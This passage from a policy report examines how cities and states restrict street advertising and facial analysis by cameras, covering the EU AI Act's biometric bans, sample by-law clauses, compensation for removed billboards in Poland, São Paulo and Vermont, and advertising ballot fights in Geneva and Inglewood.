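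A broad ban with exceptions also covers anything nobody thought of until the council or the commission exempts it, whereas a list of forbidden products leaves it legal until the council amends the list. Haarlem moved its narrow ban some way towards the broad kind by making the operator prove there is no meat. Putting the burden of proof on the operator would suit facial analysis too, because the operator has the software and the inspector doesn't.

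Exceptions can still undo a broad ban, and the one-metre rule was one such exception. Without some limit, inspectors would have had to police the inside of every shop, but any fixed distance would have left advertisements just beyond it uncovered. A limit on brightness at the pavement would have been harder to measure but closer to what the council cared about.

### What EU law forbids

The European Union already has prohibitions on facial analysis in Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Like the Dutch bans, Article 5 is a list. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording. Three of the bans in Article 5 matter most for cameras in public places.

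The ban on emotion inference applies only in workplaces and educational institutions, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. It therefore doesn't cover an advertising screen that guesses whether a shopper looks happy, but it does prohibit the shop from using the screen's camera to judge whether a cashier is happy at work.

The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that use people's bodily data to work out their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so the software that Cadillac Fairview ran in its shopping centres would probably have fallen outside the ban. The ban exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired sets of images, and the sorting of biometric data by law enforcement.

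The third ban covers live facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Police may use it:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine and foreseeable terrorist attack
- to find suspects in crimes on a fixed list that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

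Even then, the member state must first have passed a law allowing it. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in the EU database, and get permission from a court or independent authority for each use. In an emergency they may start without permission if they ask for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete everything. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. No decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may be based on the system's output alone.

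These conditions are strict, but the ban itself is narrow. It doesn't cover a supermarket that scans customers for known shoplifters, because the supermarket isn't the police, so data protection law governs that case. It also doesn't stop police from searching recorded footage afterwards, for which the Act has looser rules. The Act does define "real-time" to include short delays, so a force can't avoid the ban by holding the video for a minute before comparing the faces. The bans on emotion inference and categorisation cover selling a system as well as using it, but the ban on live facial recognition covers only its use, so companies can still supply the forces that have permission.

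The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, published in February 2025, contain more than 130 pages of advice on these bans. Like Haarlem's table, but on a larger scale, they give examples of what each ban does and doesn't cover. For instance, the emotion ban stops a supermarket from tracking its employees' emotions but not from watching customers for signs of a coming robbery. The guidelines aren't binding, the Commission calls the examples merely indicative, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur likewise tells companies to expect a case-by-case assessment.

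The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the biometric bans as they were. It added bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. A company may not sell a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not sell one whose design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, unless the system has adequate safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use the system to make such material. A city or state could copy this drafting to forbid the sale of advertising screens with cameras that any owner could turn into a recognition system by changing a setting.

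### Function, place, user or purpose

Most bans on facial analysis combine four ways of defining what they cover. The EU's rule on emotions restricts a function in certain places, and its rule on live recognition also depends on the purpose. An inspector has to check something different for each of the four.

| Line drawn by | Example | What an inspector must find out | Likely way round |
|---|---|---|---|
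| Function | EU ban on inferring race or religion from biometric data | What the software computes | Sort people by "style" or "interests" that track race |
| Place | EU ban on inferring emotions at work and school | Where the person is | Film from next door |
| User | San Francisco's ban on use by city departments | Who runs the system | Have a company run it and pass on the results |
| Purpose | EU ban on live recognition for law enforcement | Why the operator uses it | Declare another purpose |

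The user is usually the easiest to establish, because a contract or an invoice will show who it is, but a ban on one user leaves everybody else alone. Purpose is the weakest criterion by itself, because the operator declares it. Cadillac Fairview's door stickers, for example, mentioned only safety and security. Function is closest to the harm but the hardest to see. Place is harder to define than it looks, because a camera inside a shop can point out through the window. A city can avoid repeating the one-metre problem by basing the rule on where the person being watched stands, regardless of where the camera is.

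### Testing a clause on five systems

Suppose a city wants one clause to deal with five systems: a screen that counts faces, a screen that picks advertisements by age, a shop's watchlist of suspected thieves, a police van with live facial recognition, and a door lock that opens for its owner's face as a phone does. A broad draft might read:

> No person may use software to analyse the face of anyone in a place open to the public.

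This is short and easy to enforce, and it catches all five, including the lock if its camera looks on to the street. It also makes an offender of every tourist whose phone finds faces in order to focus. A narrow draft might read:

> No person may use software to identify by their face, without their consent, anyone in a place open to the public.

The ban no longer covers the tourist, the householder or either advertising screen. It still covers the shop and the police, but both could argue that the software only flags a possible match and that a guard or an officer does the identifying. Cadillac Fairview's contractor could also have gone on storing its five million lists of numbers under this ban, because nobody had used them to identify a shopper.

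A better draft bans the step that makes identification possible:

> 1. No person may use software to derive, from an image of the face of anyone in a place open to the public, (a) a template or (b) an estimate of that person's age, sex, ethnic origin, health, mood or other characteristic.
> 2. A template is any set of numbers that software could use to tell one face from another, whether or not anyone uses it to do so.
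> 3. Paragraph 1(a) does not apply to a lock that compares faces with the templates of people who asked to use it, if it deletes every other template within one second and people can open the door in another way.

| System | Broad draft | Narrow draft | Revised draft | Article 5 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen that counts faces | Banned | Allowed | Allowed if it makes no templates | Not covered |
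| Screen that picks adverts by age | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Not covered |
| Shop watchlist | Banned | Banned, but arguable | Banned | Not covered |
| Police camera van | Banned | Banned, but arguable | Banned | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Face lock on a door | Banned if it faces the street | Allowed | Allowed on conditions | Not covered |

The counting screen's software can follow a face from one video frame to the next by the position of the rectangle around it, and so count each person once while they stay in view. To tell whether the same person came back later, the software needs a template of the face, which the revised draft forbids. Advertisers would lose their count of repeat viewers, a measure some people will think harmless.

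The owner of the screen that picks advertisements by age might avoid the ban by claiming that the software doesn't estimate anyone's age and only predicts which advertisement will hold the viewer's attention. The draft ends its list with "or other characteristic" to prevent this. But those words are vague, and a court could reasonably ask whether they cover wearing glasses.

The clause's most serious drawback is that, as drafted, it would stop the police from using a facial recognition van to look for an abducted child. A city that wants an exception could borrow the one in the EU's AI Act, which lists the permitted purposes and requires prior permission, but it should also limit the exception to the police. An exception for "preventing crime" that didn't name them would also allow the shop's watchlist.

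Paragraph 3 is long because a face lock has to examine everyone who comes to the door, including the postman, to tell who lives there. The condition about another way in is meant to stop shops such as supermarkets from putting a "lock" on the entrance, inviting customers to enrol, and shutting everyone else out.

The revised draft also covers only faces. A shop could still use build, walk and clothing to follow one person around a store for an afternoon. The EU's term "biometric data" covers a person's walk but probably not their clothing. If the city replaced "an image of the face of anyone" with "an image of anyone", the ban would cover tracking by clothing too. But it would also cover a pedestrian crossing that holds traffic when its camera detects somebody with a walking frame.

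## Choosing the legal instrument and the timetable for removal

A clause like the one drafted above has no force until a government puts it into a contract, a by-law or a statute. The choice among them determines how soon the limit starts, whom it binds and who pays. A city's simplest option is to act as landlord on sites it owns, but it must then wait for the lease to end.

### Letting the contract run out

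In November 2014, Grenoble's contracts for JCDecaux's poster columns and advertising panels had five weeks left, ending on 31 December. The city decided not to invite bids for new contracts. A French government reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, treats such a decision as part of a council's ordinary powers. The company had no obvious claim to compensation, because its rights ended with the contracts.

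JCDecaux (2014) estimated that removal cost the city €653,000 a year in lost income, or about €2,000 for each of the 326 signs. Those signs covered more than 2,000 square metres, according to Ville de Grenoble's *2e phase d’installation du mobilier 100% information publique, associative et culturelle*. Much of that space probably carried the city's own notices, since the city's press file, *De la publicité à l’expression publique*, lists 273 panels under the JCDecaux contract, each with advertising on one face and municipal notices on the other. Grenoble therefore lost its free notice boards as well, and later installed its own.

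Advertising also stayed on the bus shelters, which came under a separate contract between JCDecaux and the transport authority for the whole urban area. That contract ran until June 2019. The authority was earning more than €500,000 a year from it, and JCDecaux replaced broken glass free of charge, more than 1,000 panels in some years. The authority chose advertising again for the next contract. JCDecaux (2019) announced in April 2019 that it had won the contract, which covered more than 1,100 new shelters for 12 years at no cost to the authority. In September 2025 the authority's successor invited bids for shelters in the outer districts, some with advertising, for five years from February 2026, according to a notice in BOAMP (2025), the French bulletin of public contracts. So a city often described as the first in Europe to ban street advertising will probably have it at bus stops until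 at least 2031.

Helsinki will have to wait much longer than Grenoble did. On 7 October 2026 its council voted to ban advertisements for flights, cruises and fossil-fuel cars on the advertising space it controls. But the city's contracts run until 31 March 2035 and it can't change them unilaterally, according to Xinhua's *Helsinki moves to restrict high-emission travel ads to meet climate goals* (2026). Euronews' *This EU capital just voted to ban fossil fuel adverts for good* (2026) put the possible delay at ten years, but the contracts end about eight and a half years after the vote. Helsinki aims to cut its direct emissions by 85 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, so the ban would start years after that deadline.

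The list of products may also be out of date by then. The ferry operator Tallink Silja said it was developing biofuels that could be available by 2035, and it could then reasonably ask why its cruises were still on the list. Helsinki could try to shorten the wait by offering its advertising operators something in return for an earlier change, since the contracts rule out only a change the city makes alone.

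### By-laws and state laws

In Amsterdam the responsible alderman also preferred to work through contracts, but the council chose a by-law, which can take effect before existing contracts expire. A by-law can also bind owners of private hoardings, who have no contract with the city. But partway through their contracts, it restricts what the city's own operators can sell. An operator that bid for the right to sell any lawful advertisement may then ask for a lower rent, which the alderman has to negotiate.

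A by-law applies only within the city boundary. This matters little for a bus shelter, but on a country road a company can move its billboard a mile into the next town. Vermont's legislators avoided the problem in 1968 by passing a state law that covered every public road, including those in towns that would never have acted. In return they had to accept the five-year phase-out and the official signs for local businesses. In 2020 the legislature also used a state law to bar police throughout Vermont from using facial recognition without its authorisation.

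### The Highway Beautification Act

Congress had already tried to control billboards nationwide with the Highway Beautification Act of 1965. The Act required each state to control signs within 660 feet of interstates and other main highways built with federal aid, and a state that refused could lose 10 per cent of its federal highway money. Billboards remained legal in commercial and industrial areas. A state that made an owner take down a lawful sign had to pay compensation, and the federal government would cover 75 per cent. A state could adopt stricter limits, as Vermont did three years later, but it still had to compensate owners for lawful signs it removed beside these highways.

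Under the Act, a state did not have to remove a sign if the federal share of the funding was unavailable, and Congress largely stopped providing that money in the early 1980s. Many signs that did not meet the Act's standards therefore legally stayed in place.

Congress also made it harder for cities to go further on their own. Some cities had been using amortisation instead of compensation, letting owners keep a forbidden sign for some years to recover its cost. In 1978 Congress amended the Act to require cash compensation for owners of lawful signs beside the controlled highways, even when a city ordered the removal under its own zoning rules. Cities could still use amortisation on other streets if state law allowed it. But the best billboard sites are beside main highways, where the Act, which was intended to reduce billboards, had made them more expensive to remove.

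### Poland's optional ban

Poland's Landscape Act of 2015 lets each municipal council decide whether to pass a resolution that sets rules for advertising structures throughout its area or bans them entirely, apart from shop signs. Before the Act, councils could set such rules only in local zoning plans, which covered a fairly small part of the country. Kamińska (2025) explains in *Odszkodowanie za szkodę planistyczną związaną z wejściem w życie uchwały krajobrazowej* that zoning plans normally let people go on using their land as before, whereas an advertising resolution must set a deadline for existing signs to comply, at least 12 months after it takes effect. A council can exempt existing fences from the deadline, but not existing billboards.

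The Act gave councils great power over signs but did not require them to use it. According to Emerging Europe, only a handful of cities have done so. The Act also contained no provisions on compensation.

| Instrument | Example | Wait before it takes effect | Reach | Main cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract not renewed | Grenoble, 2014 | Five weeks | Sites under that contract | €653,000 a year in lost income |
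| Limit in the next contract | Helsinki, 2026 | Until 2035 | Space the city controls | Depends on terms still to be agreed |
| City by-law | Amsterdam, 2026 | Under four months, with fines from 2027 | Private sites as well as the city's | Inspection, and possible claims by operators |
| State law | Vermont, 1968 | Phase-out over five years | Every public road in the state | Official signs for businesses |
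| National funding condition | United States, 1965 | Depends on each state and on federal money | Land beside main highways | Compensation, three quarters of it federal |
| National law that lets councils act | Poland, 2015 | At least 12 months after a council's resolution takes effect | Municipalities that choose to act | Compensation, with no rules for it yet |

### Ninety days in São Paulo

São Paulo gave owners much less time than Vermont and paid them nothing. The Clean City Law took effect on 1 January 2007, and private properties had until 1 April to comply. The city's own account, in the NYC Global Partners report, gives the period as 90 days, as does the Rapid Transition Alliance, a group that promotes fast environmental change. Emerging Europe gives it as a year. The council had passed the law the previous September, so owners had about six months' warning. The Rapid Transition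 Alliance adds that the billboard market quickly collapsed once advertisers refused to commit money to space that might soon be illegal, so orders had begun to fall before anyone took down a sign.

The city described its own cost as "close to zero", because owners had to remove their signs at their own expense or risk heavy fines. This was easier where billboards were unlicensed, since their owners had little claim to compensation. But the law treated licensed companies no better, giving them the same 90 days as companies that had copied someone else's licence number.

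### What a removed sign is worth

How much a legal owner loses depends on the method of valuation. Suppose a sign cost $50,000 and should last ten years, and six of those have passed. If its value falls by the same amount each year, the owner has not yet recovered

$50,000 × (10 − 6) / 10 = $20,000.

Under amortisation, the government waits while the owner recovers this sum. After four more years the unrecovered cost is zero, and the government can order the sign removed without paying for it. A shorter period leaves the owner with part of the cost, as the table shows for the periods governments have chosen.

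| Time allowed | Where | Unrecovered cost per sign at the deadline | For 1,000 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | São Paulo | About $18,750 | About $18.8 million |
| 12 months | Polish legal minimum | $15,000 | $15 million |
| 2 years | Kraków | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 5 years | Vermont | $0 | $0 |
| 8½ years | Helsinki, waiting for contracts to end | $0 | $0 |

Billboard owners have good reason to prefer a valuation based on income. Suppose the same sign earns $12,000 a year after rent, electricity and repairs. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, four more years of that income are worth about $38,000 today. If the owner could expect to keep replacing the sign indefinitely, it would be worth $12,000 / 0.10 = $120,000. Removing 1,000 such signs would cost $20 million by the first method, $38 million if each is valued on four years of income, and $120 million if each is valued on indefinite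 income.

Most of the difference between the lowest and highest figures comes from the value of the site and of the legal right to advertise there. The sign's owner may have paid for the site through rent, but the government granted the right. A city that has already banned new signs may have increased the amount it has to pay by making the old ones scarcer.

The case against compensating owners for lost income is that governments routinely restrict businesses without making up their lost profits. When a state bans a product, it seldom pays the shops that used to sell it. But a billboard has hardly any use except to earn money from advertising, so an owner who receives only the depreciated cost of the steel loses nearly all of its value. Amortisation has a weakness too, because its result depends on the official life of the sign, and a sign that is worthless on paper may stand for another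 twenty years if somebody replaces the panels.

### The Polish ruling on compensation

Polish courts had to decide whether a grace period was enough. Cityboard, a Warsaw advertising company, challenged a council's resolution, and the Supreme Administrative Court referred the question to the Constitutional Tribunal. On 12 December 2023, in case P 20/19, five judges unanimously found the Landscape Act unconstitutional insofar as it forced owners to remove signs built with official permission without giving them a legal way to claim compensation (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok Trybunału Konstytucyjnego z dnia 12 grudnia 2023 r*, 2023).

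The Tribunal's argument, as Kamińska describes it, uses a broad definition of expropriation that includes limiting a property right as well as taking the property. The Polish constitution allows expropriation only for a public purpose and with just compensation. Tidying up the landscape was a public purpose, but owners who had to dismantle lawful billboards at their own expense lost money and the use of a right, so the state owed them compensation. The minimum period of 12 months reduced the harm to owners but did not replace compensation. The judges also objected that the Act treated owners who had obtained a permit exactly like those who hadn't, which undermined people's trust in the state. The same objection applies to the Clean City Law.

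The ruling left the provision in the Act, but courts could no longer apply it to lawful signs as it stood. The ruling's effect on each city depended heavily on timing. Poznań's council passed its resolution in July 2023. In January 2024 a regional court annulled the terms on existing signs and left the rest in force, so Poznań's rules now effectively cover only new signs.

Gdańsk and Kraków had started earlier. Gdańsk passed its resolution in February 2018 and by March 2021 was fining a company that had left a board standing, according to a case in the Centralna Baza Orzeczeń Sądów Administracyjnych, the database of Polish administrative court rulings. Kraków's council passed its resolution in February 2020, having simplified an earlier draft after a court annulled Łódź's pioneering version. It gave owners two years from 1 July 2020, a period that ended nearly eighteen months before the Tribunal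 ruled, so many had already complied. By 2025 Kraków had issued about 500 decisions and imposed about 11.2 million zlotys in fines, of which about 5.2 million were in dispute, according to *Uchwała krajobrazowa*, a presentation by Bartnik, the deputy head of the city's architecture department. The city had also begun rewriting the resolution, partly because businesses and officials found it severe and hard to interpret.

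In June 2024 the regional court dismissed every complaint against Kraków's resolution in its first test after the ruling (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Krakowie, *II SA/Kr 647/20*, 2024). Five companies appealed, and their appeal raises a problem for any city that restricts advertising through a by-law while holding advertising contracts of its own. Kraków bans private digital signs larger than 18 square metres, but the resolution exempts the site of an arena run by a municipal company, where the screen covers nearly 535 square metres. It also allows an advertising panel on each bus shelter, although city officials had classed shelters with such panels as mainly advertising structures when they wanted to tax them.

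In *II OSK 1153/25* (2026), Poland's Supreme Administrative Court (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny) suspended the case and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether EU law on services allows an advertising ban to exempt some sites, and whether it matters that the body making the rule owns or profits from those sites. The judges observed that if a giant screen on a municipal building doesn't spoil the landscape, an identical private one shouldn't either. If the Court of Justice agrees, cities that ban private billboards while selling space on their own bus shelters will have to justify the difference or end it.

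Poland still has no rules for compensation. A Senate committee proposed some in April 2024, but Kamińska considers them poorly targeted. Only landowners could claim, although advertising companies put up many of the signs on rented land. Claimants would have to show that they could no longer use their land as before, which is seldom true of a field with a billboard in one corner. The mayor would set the amount, and the municipality would pay it. With some hesitation, Kamińska accepts the draft's rule that compensation would cover only actual losses, because the state doesn't normally compensate businesses for profits that a new restriction prevents.

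In March 2026 the Polish government declined for now to change the law in response to a petition. In its reply, *Zawiadomienie o sposobie załatwienia petycji* (2026), the Ministerstwo Rozwoju i Technologii promised an analytical report by the end of the year. Daniel (2026) argues in *Uchwały krajobrazowe pozostaną martwe bez przepisów o odszkodowaniach* that lawful billboards will stay until parliament finds a compensation scheme that municipalities can afford.

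In an Opole case reported in August 2026, the Supreme Administrative Court held that the Tribunal's ruling protects only lawfully built structures, and that a city can order the immediate removal of illegal ones (*Rzeczpospolita's Tablice reklamowe do rozbiórki. Zapadł ważny wyrok NSA (2026)*). A Polish city with an accurate register of permits can therefore identify illegal billboards and have them removed without paying compensation.

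### Switching off the software

Removing facial analysis should cost far less than removing billboards, because the equipment can stay. Suppose a company pays $400 a year per screen for audience measurement software on 1,000 advertising screens with cameras. If a ban starts halfway through the licence year, the company loses half the annual fee, or $200,000. It can still use the cameras to detect broken displays or count people, if the ban allows that. Companies don't need five years to uninstall software, and São Paulo's 90 days would be more than enough.

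The company could still claim much more by counting lost income. If audience figures let it charge $1,000 a year more for each screen, and a court capitalised that at 10 per cent, the loss would be $10,000 a screen, or $10 million in all. A city should therefore say in the rule whether it will pay compensation and how it will calculate the amount. The company would have a weaker case than a billboard owner, though, because it could still sell advertisements on every screen.

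If the cameras stay in place, owners can easily restart the banned analysis. Radio Kraków's *Duże billboardy znikają z Krakowa* reported that the city required owners to remove billboard frames and supports along with the posters. People can see when a billboard frame is empty, but Cadillac Fairview's directories looked the same whether the software was on or off. A city could require owners to fit a shutter over any camera whose only purpose was the banned analysis. A shutter would cost a few dollars, and passers-by could see whether it was closed.

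Stored face data needs its own deletion deadline. Uninstalling the software leaves the templates on a server, and a contractor may hold further copies, as Mappedin did. The US Federal Trade Commission addressed this in its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received the data to do the same.

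The order of these steps matters, because an owner that deletes everything on the first day also destroys the evidence of what it collected. A workable timetable might be:

- Day 1: the owner stops analysing faces.
- Day 30: the owner declares what data it holds, where the copies are and who has received them.
- Days 31 to 75: the regulator inspects a sample and tells the owner to keep anything it needs for a case.
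- Day 90: the owner deletes the rest, and its contractors confirm in writing that they have done so.

Contracts for the software can also still be running when a ban takes effect. When a new law makes a private agreement illegal to carry out, courts often release both sides, so a shopping centre could probably stop paying for face analysis it can no longer use. A city that has itself signed a contract for the software is in a weaker position, because a court may not let it get out of its own contract by passing a law against it. It is safer for the city to use the contract's termination clause, if there is one, or to stop using the software at once and let the contract run out.

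### Procurement rules and rules for private users

A procurement rule sets conditions on what a government buys. San Francisco's 2019 law, for instance, requires departments to get approval from the city's elected supervisors before acquiring surveillance technology. Such a rule takes effect with the next purchase, costs little and needs no inspectors in private buildings. It can also bind companies that want a city's business. A street furniture contract could bar the supplier from deriving face templates, require it to name every subcontractor and report software updates, and let the city examine the system.

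The contract should also let the city change these terms if the council changes its policy. Helsinki's contracts evidently have no such clause for advertising. If a city signs a 12-year contract for digital bus shelters in 2026 without this clause, it may have to accept whatever the supplier installs until 2038.

Procurement rules don't cover a supermarket that buys its own cameras. To cover it, a government needs a rule for private users, such as the one Portland, Oregon, adopted in 2020 for businesses open to the public. Since 2008, Illinois has required private companies to get written consent before they collect a person's face data. The Illinois law exempts government agencies, so it omits almost exactly the users that San Francisco's law covers. A city that wants to cover both the police and the supermarket needs two rules or one carefully drafted by-law, and the rule for private users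 will meet stronger objections about property and contracts.

### When a higher government steps in

A higher level of government can undo any of these choices through preemption, which takes away a lower government's power to make its own rules. The 1978 change to the Highway Beautification Act was a mild form of preemption, since cities could still remove billboards but had to pay to do so. Recent proposals on AI in the United States go further.

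In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and their cities from enforcing most laws regulating AI systems for ten years. Portland's ban on private use of facial recognition would probably have become unenforceable. Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on new federal money for broadband, so that a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money. The Highway Beautification Act had also used federal funding to influence states, but its aim was to get them to regulate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

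President Trump returned to the idea in an executive order of December 2025. It set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with laws they judged too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so this one also called for Congress to pass a national standard. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a standard that would override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI.

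Both the order and the recommendations would let states decide how their own governments buy and use AI. A procurement rule is therefore the instrument most likely to survive, even though it covers the fewest cameras. Under the White House's plan, a city could probably keep facial analysis out of its police vans and bus shelters, but it might lose the power to ban it in supermarkets.

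## Winning the vote against organised opposition

A city can let an advertising contract lapse without much argument, but a by-law or a statute needs a majority, and advertising companies usually have months to stop one from forming. They lost in São Paulo, by 45 votes to 1, and won in Geneva.

### Forty-five to one

Gilberto Kassab had never been elected mayor when he proposed the Clean City Law. He was deputy to José Serra and took over when Serra resigned in March 2006 to run for state governor. Within months he had made the clean-up his main project. Planetizen, a planning news site, attributes the law's success largely to his determination and to unnamed key allies among the city's elite. He evidently had support in the press too. Rohter quoted Roberto Pompeu de Toledo, a columnist for the magazine Veja, who called the law a rare victory of the public interest over private interests.

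Kassab's politics probably helped too. He belonged to a conservative, pro-business party and often said he objected only to excessive advertising, so opponents' comparison of the future city to North Korea was hard to believe.

The council had 55 members, so nine did not vote for or against. Dalton Silvano, who worked in advertising, cast the only vote against and told Rohter that the city would become "a sadder, duller place". Few councillors probably wanted to defend an industry whose billboards were mostly illegal. Vinicius Galvão, a reporter for the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, told WNYC Studios, a New York radio producer, that advertisers accepted the need for action but wanted the city to set criteria instead of imposing a ban. São Paulo already had criteria, which the companies had ignored.

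The council also made the vote easier by leaving bus shelters and other street furniture to a later law, so it did not have to decide whether the city itself could keep earning money from advertising.

Shopkeepers were a bigger worry than the billboard companies, because there were far more of them and they had to pay for new signs. Many fought the restrictions at first, according to NYC Global Partners, and the city held meetings to explain the law and its benefits to them. City officials described these meetings as part of carrying out the law, so the meetings may have done more to secure compliance than to win the vote. The city's best-known figure for public support also comes from after the vote. In a 2007 survey, when people could already see the result, more than 70 per cent of residents approved of the ban. The ban did not stop Kassab from winning the 2008 election, with about 61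 per cent of the vote in the second round.

### Who forecast the losses?

Accounts of the law often say that the industry predicted losses of $133 million and 20,000 jobs. A 2007 article in the British magazine Creative Review attributed only the jobs figure to an industry source, the trade body Sepex. It described the $133 million as a prediction of lost advertising revenue that had "surfaced in the press", without naming who had calculated it.

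Nobody seems to have checked either forecast. The city's account, which NYC Global Partners published four years after the ban took effect, covers costs and public approval but has no figure for employment. The forecast of 20,000 jobs looks high beside the number of billboards. It implies about 1.5 jobs per billboard on Brazzil's count of 13,000, and 3.6 on the 5,500 that the billboard companies' spokesman gave. Sepex may have included printers, sign makers and people who put up shop signs, but the trade can't easily claim both that it had few billboards and that a very large workforce depended on them.

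The forecast also assumed that advertisers would stop spending the money, but they could move it to newspapers, television or the internet. The industry often makes this point itself. A leader in The Times, which the advertising lawyers at Lewis Silkin quoted in a blog post on Geneva, noted that opponents of such bans like to say the same amount of advertising will appear elsewhere. If so, some of the jobs will move too, though the people who paste up posters may not get them.

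The industry's campaign also came late. The council passed the law in September, and an advertisers' association called it "unreal, ineffective and fascist" in a statement on 2 October, according to Creative Review. Clear Channel ran a poster campaign promoting outdoor media as culture shortly before the ban took effect. By then the companies could only hope that a court would stop the ban.

### Letting the voters decide

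Supporters of a ban in Geneva had to persuade the public as well as the councillors. In March 2023 the city's voters rejected a ban on commercial advertising in public space, with about 52 per cent against. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes a debate along party lines, in which the left disliked consumerism and the right worried about the income of a city already deep in debt. The firm is not neutral, since it says that advertising pays its fees.

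They also reported that the ban might affect only 10 per cent of poster sites, because the rest were on private land or carried public service messages. A ban that small would cost the city less, but most of the posters would remain, so the sponsors were asking people to accept a loss of public income for a change they might barely notice. São Paulo's law threatened more businesses, but its purpose was easy to see.

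The promise of revenue does not always persuade voters, however. In 2014, about 56 per cent of voters in Santa Clarita, a city north of Los Angeles, rejected a deal to replace 96 old billboards beside a railway with three digital ones beside freeways. Supporters said the deal would remove blight and give the city a new source of income, according to the San Fernando Valley Business Journal's *Santa Clarita Rejects Billboard Plan*. Opponents said local businesses would not be able to advertise on the new screens.

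Voters in Geneva and Santa Clarita chose to leave things as they were, as did Alaska's in 1998, when they backed their state's existing ban. Three votes prove little, but they suggest that it is easier to win a majority for keeping billboards out than for taking them down. A council that can pass a ban itself, as São Paulo's did, avoids this difficulty until the next election.

Companies can also appeal to a city's pride. In 2026 opponents of a proposed ban in Christchurch, New Zealand, warned that it would make the city a "backwater", as the headline of the Otago Daily Times' *Battle over billboards* put it. Silvano made a similar prediction about São Paulo. Such predictions are hard to disprove before a ban takes effect, but campaigners for the ban in Christchurch can point to São Paulo, whereas Kassab had no example from another large city.

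### Inglewood's two sets of billboard owners

Inglewood, a city beside Los Angeles, has three large entertainment venues: SoFi Stadium, the Intuit Dome and the Kia Forum. It also has dozens of digital billboards, many on city land and most run by WOW Media. In 2025 the council gave WOW an exclusive contract for more than 100 screens along its busiest streets, according to LA Local. Businesses linked to the venues sued over the lack of competitive bidding and lost on most points in June 2026. Meanwhile, they paid for a campaign to put a ban on the ballot.

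The resulting Measure BB would ban most commercial advertising on streets, pavements and similar public land (Murtaugh Barish, 2026, *Your LA Local Voter Guide*). WOW responded by funding a rival proposal to raise taxes on stadium tickets and another to cap parking fees, but the parking proposal did not get enough signatures. In July the council voted 4 to 0 to put the advertising ban and the ticket tax on the November ballot.

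The two sides had spent more than $3.4 million by then, or about $53 for each of the city's 64,416 registered voters. The venues spent $2.1 million and the committee backed by WOW spent almost $1.3 million, according to LAist's *Campaigns backed by stadium and billboard companies have spent $3.4M* (2026). WOW's allies could also campaign on the screens the measure threatened, while its opponents would have had to buy that publicity. A photograph in LAist's *Inglewood’s billboard battles just got weirder* (2026) shows a screen that reads "Help struggling stadium owners buy a third yacht".

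The joke worked because the venues have billboards themselves. Scott Krantz, WOW's chief executive, said in CBS News' *How one of Southern California's biggest entertainment hubs has become a battleground* that the measure would protect the venues' 30 "massive" billboards, which stand on private land. Gerard McCallum, SoFi Stadium's project manager, answered that those had gone through a public process and he wanted the same for the city's. Both statements can be true. If the measure took effect, the venues would have some of the only large screens left for the crowds at the 2027 Super Bowl and the 2028 Olympics.

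In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this sort of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. In Inglewood, the Baptists are the residents who hate the screens. One of them, Dallas Fowler, told CBS News that the billboards were "junkie" and blight, and another, Charles Braggs, called them dangerous because drivers try to read them. Rich allies paid for a campaign that these residents probably couldn't have afforded. But their funding let Mayor James Butts describe the campaign as the work of Stan Kroenke, SoFi Stadium's owner, and the city did so in a lawsuit to keep the measure off the ballot.

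The city had a financial interest in the screens, which have brought in between $1.6 million and $7.5 million a year since 2018, according to LA Local. Butts told CBS News that they had earned more than $30 million in a decade and paid for pre-kindergarten classes, programmes for older people and pothole repairs. Critics replied that the revenue was less than 1 per cent of the city's $454 million budget.

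The critics are right about an average year, when $3 million is about 0.7 per cent of the budget. In the best year the share was nearer 1.7 per cent. But the council has the most control over its general fund, which is smaller. LA Local puts the ticket tax at $21.7 million, or almost 9 per cent of that fund, which implies a total of about $240 million. The screens' best year would be worth about 3 per cent of the general fund. A campaigner who wants to argue that a city can do without advertising money should therefore check that share first, because the mayor will look at it too.

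Local business owners were divided. Khnum Alexander, who sells menswear, called the screens "monstrosities" and told LA Local that businesses like his couldn't afford to advertise on them. Will McDaniel, who owns a driving school on the same street, was "all for" them. Bishop Johnny Young, a local pastor, told the council that it should not give up millions of dollars to please billionaires and stadium developers. Most speakers at the July meeting made a similar argument.

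Inglewood voted on the measure on 3 November 2026, but Butts had already told LA Local that the city would fight it in court if it passed. His own position had weakened. *Inglewood mayor and the leading challenger say they’re ready for a runoff* (Murtaugh Barish and Peters, 2026) reported early results that gave him 29.88 per cent of the vote for mayor, behind Gloria Gray, a councillor, with 34.51 per cent. Gray had called for an audit of the billboard revenue. The council rejected it later that month, as LAist's *Inglewood City Council rejects effort to audit billboard revenue* (2026) reported, so voters have to take the figure of $30 million largely on trust.

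### JCDecaux's warning to Amsterdam

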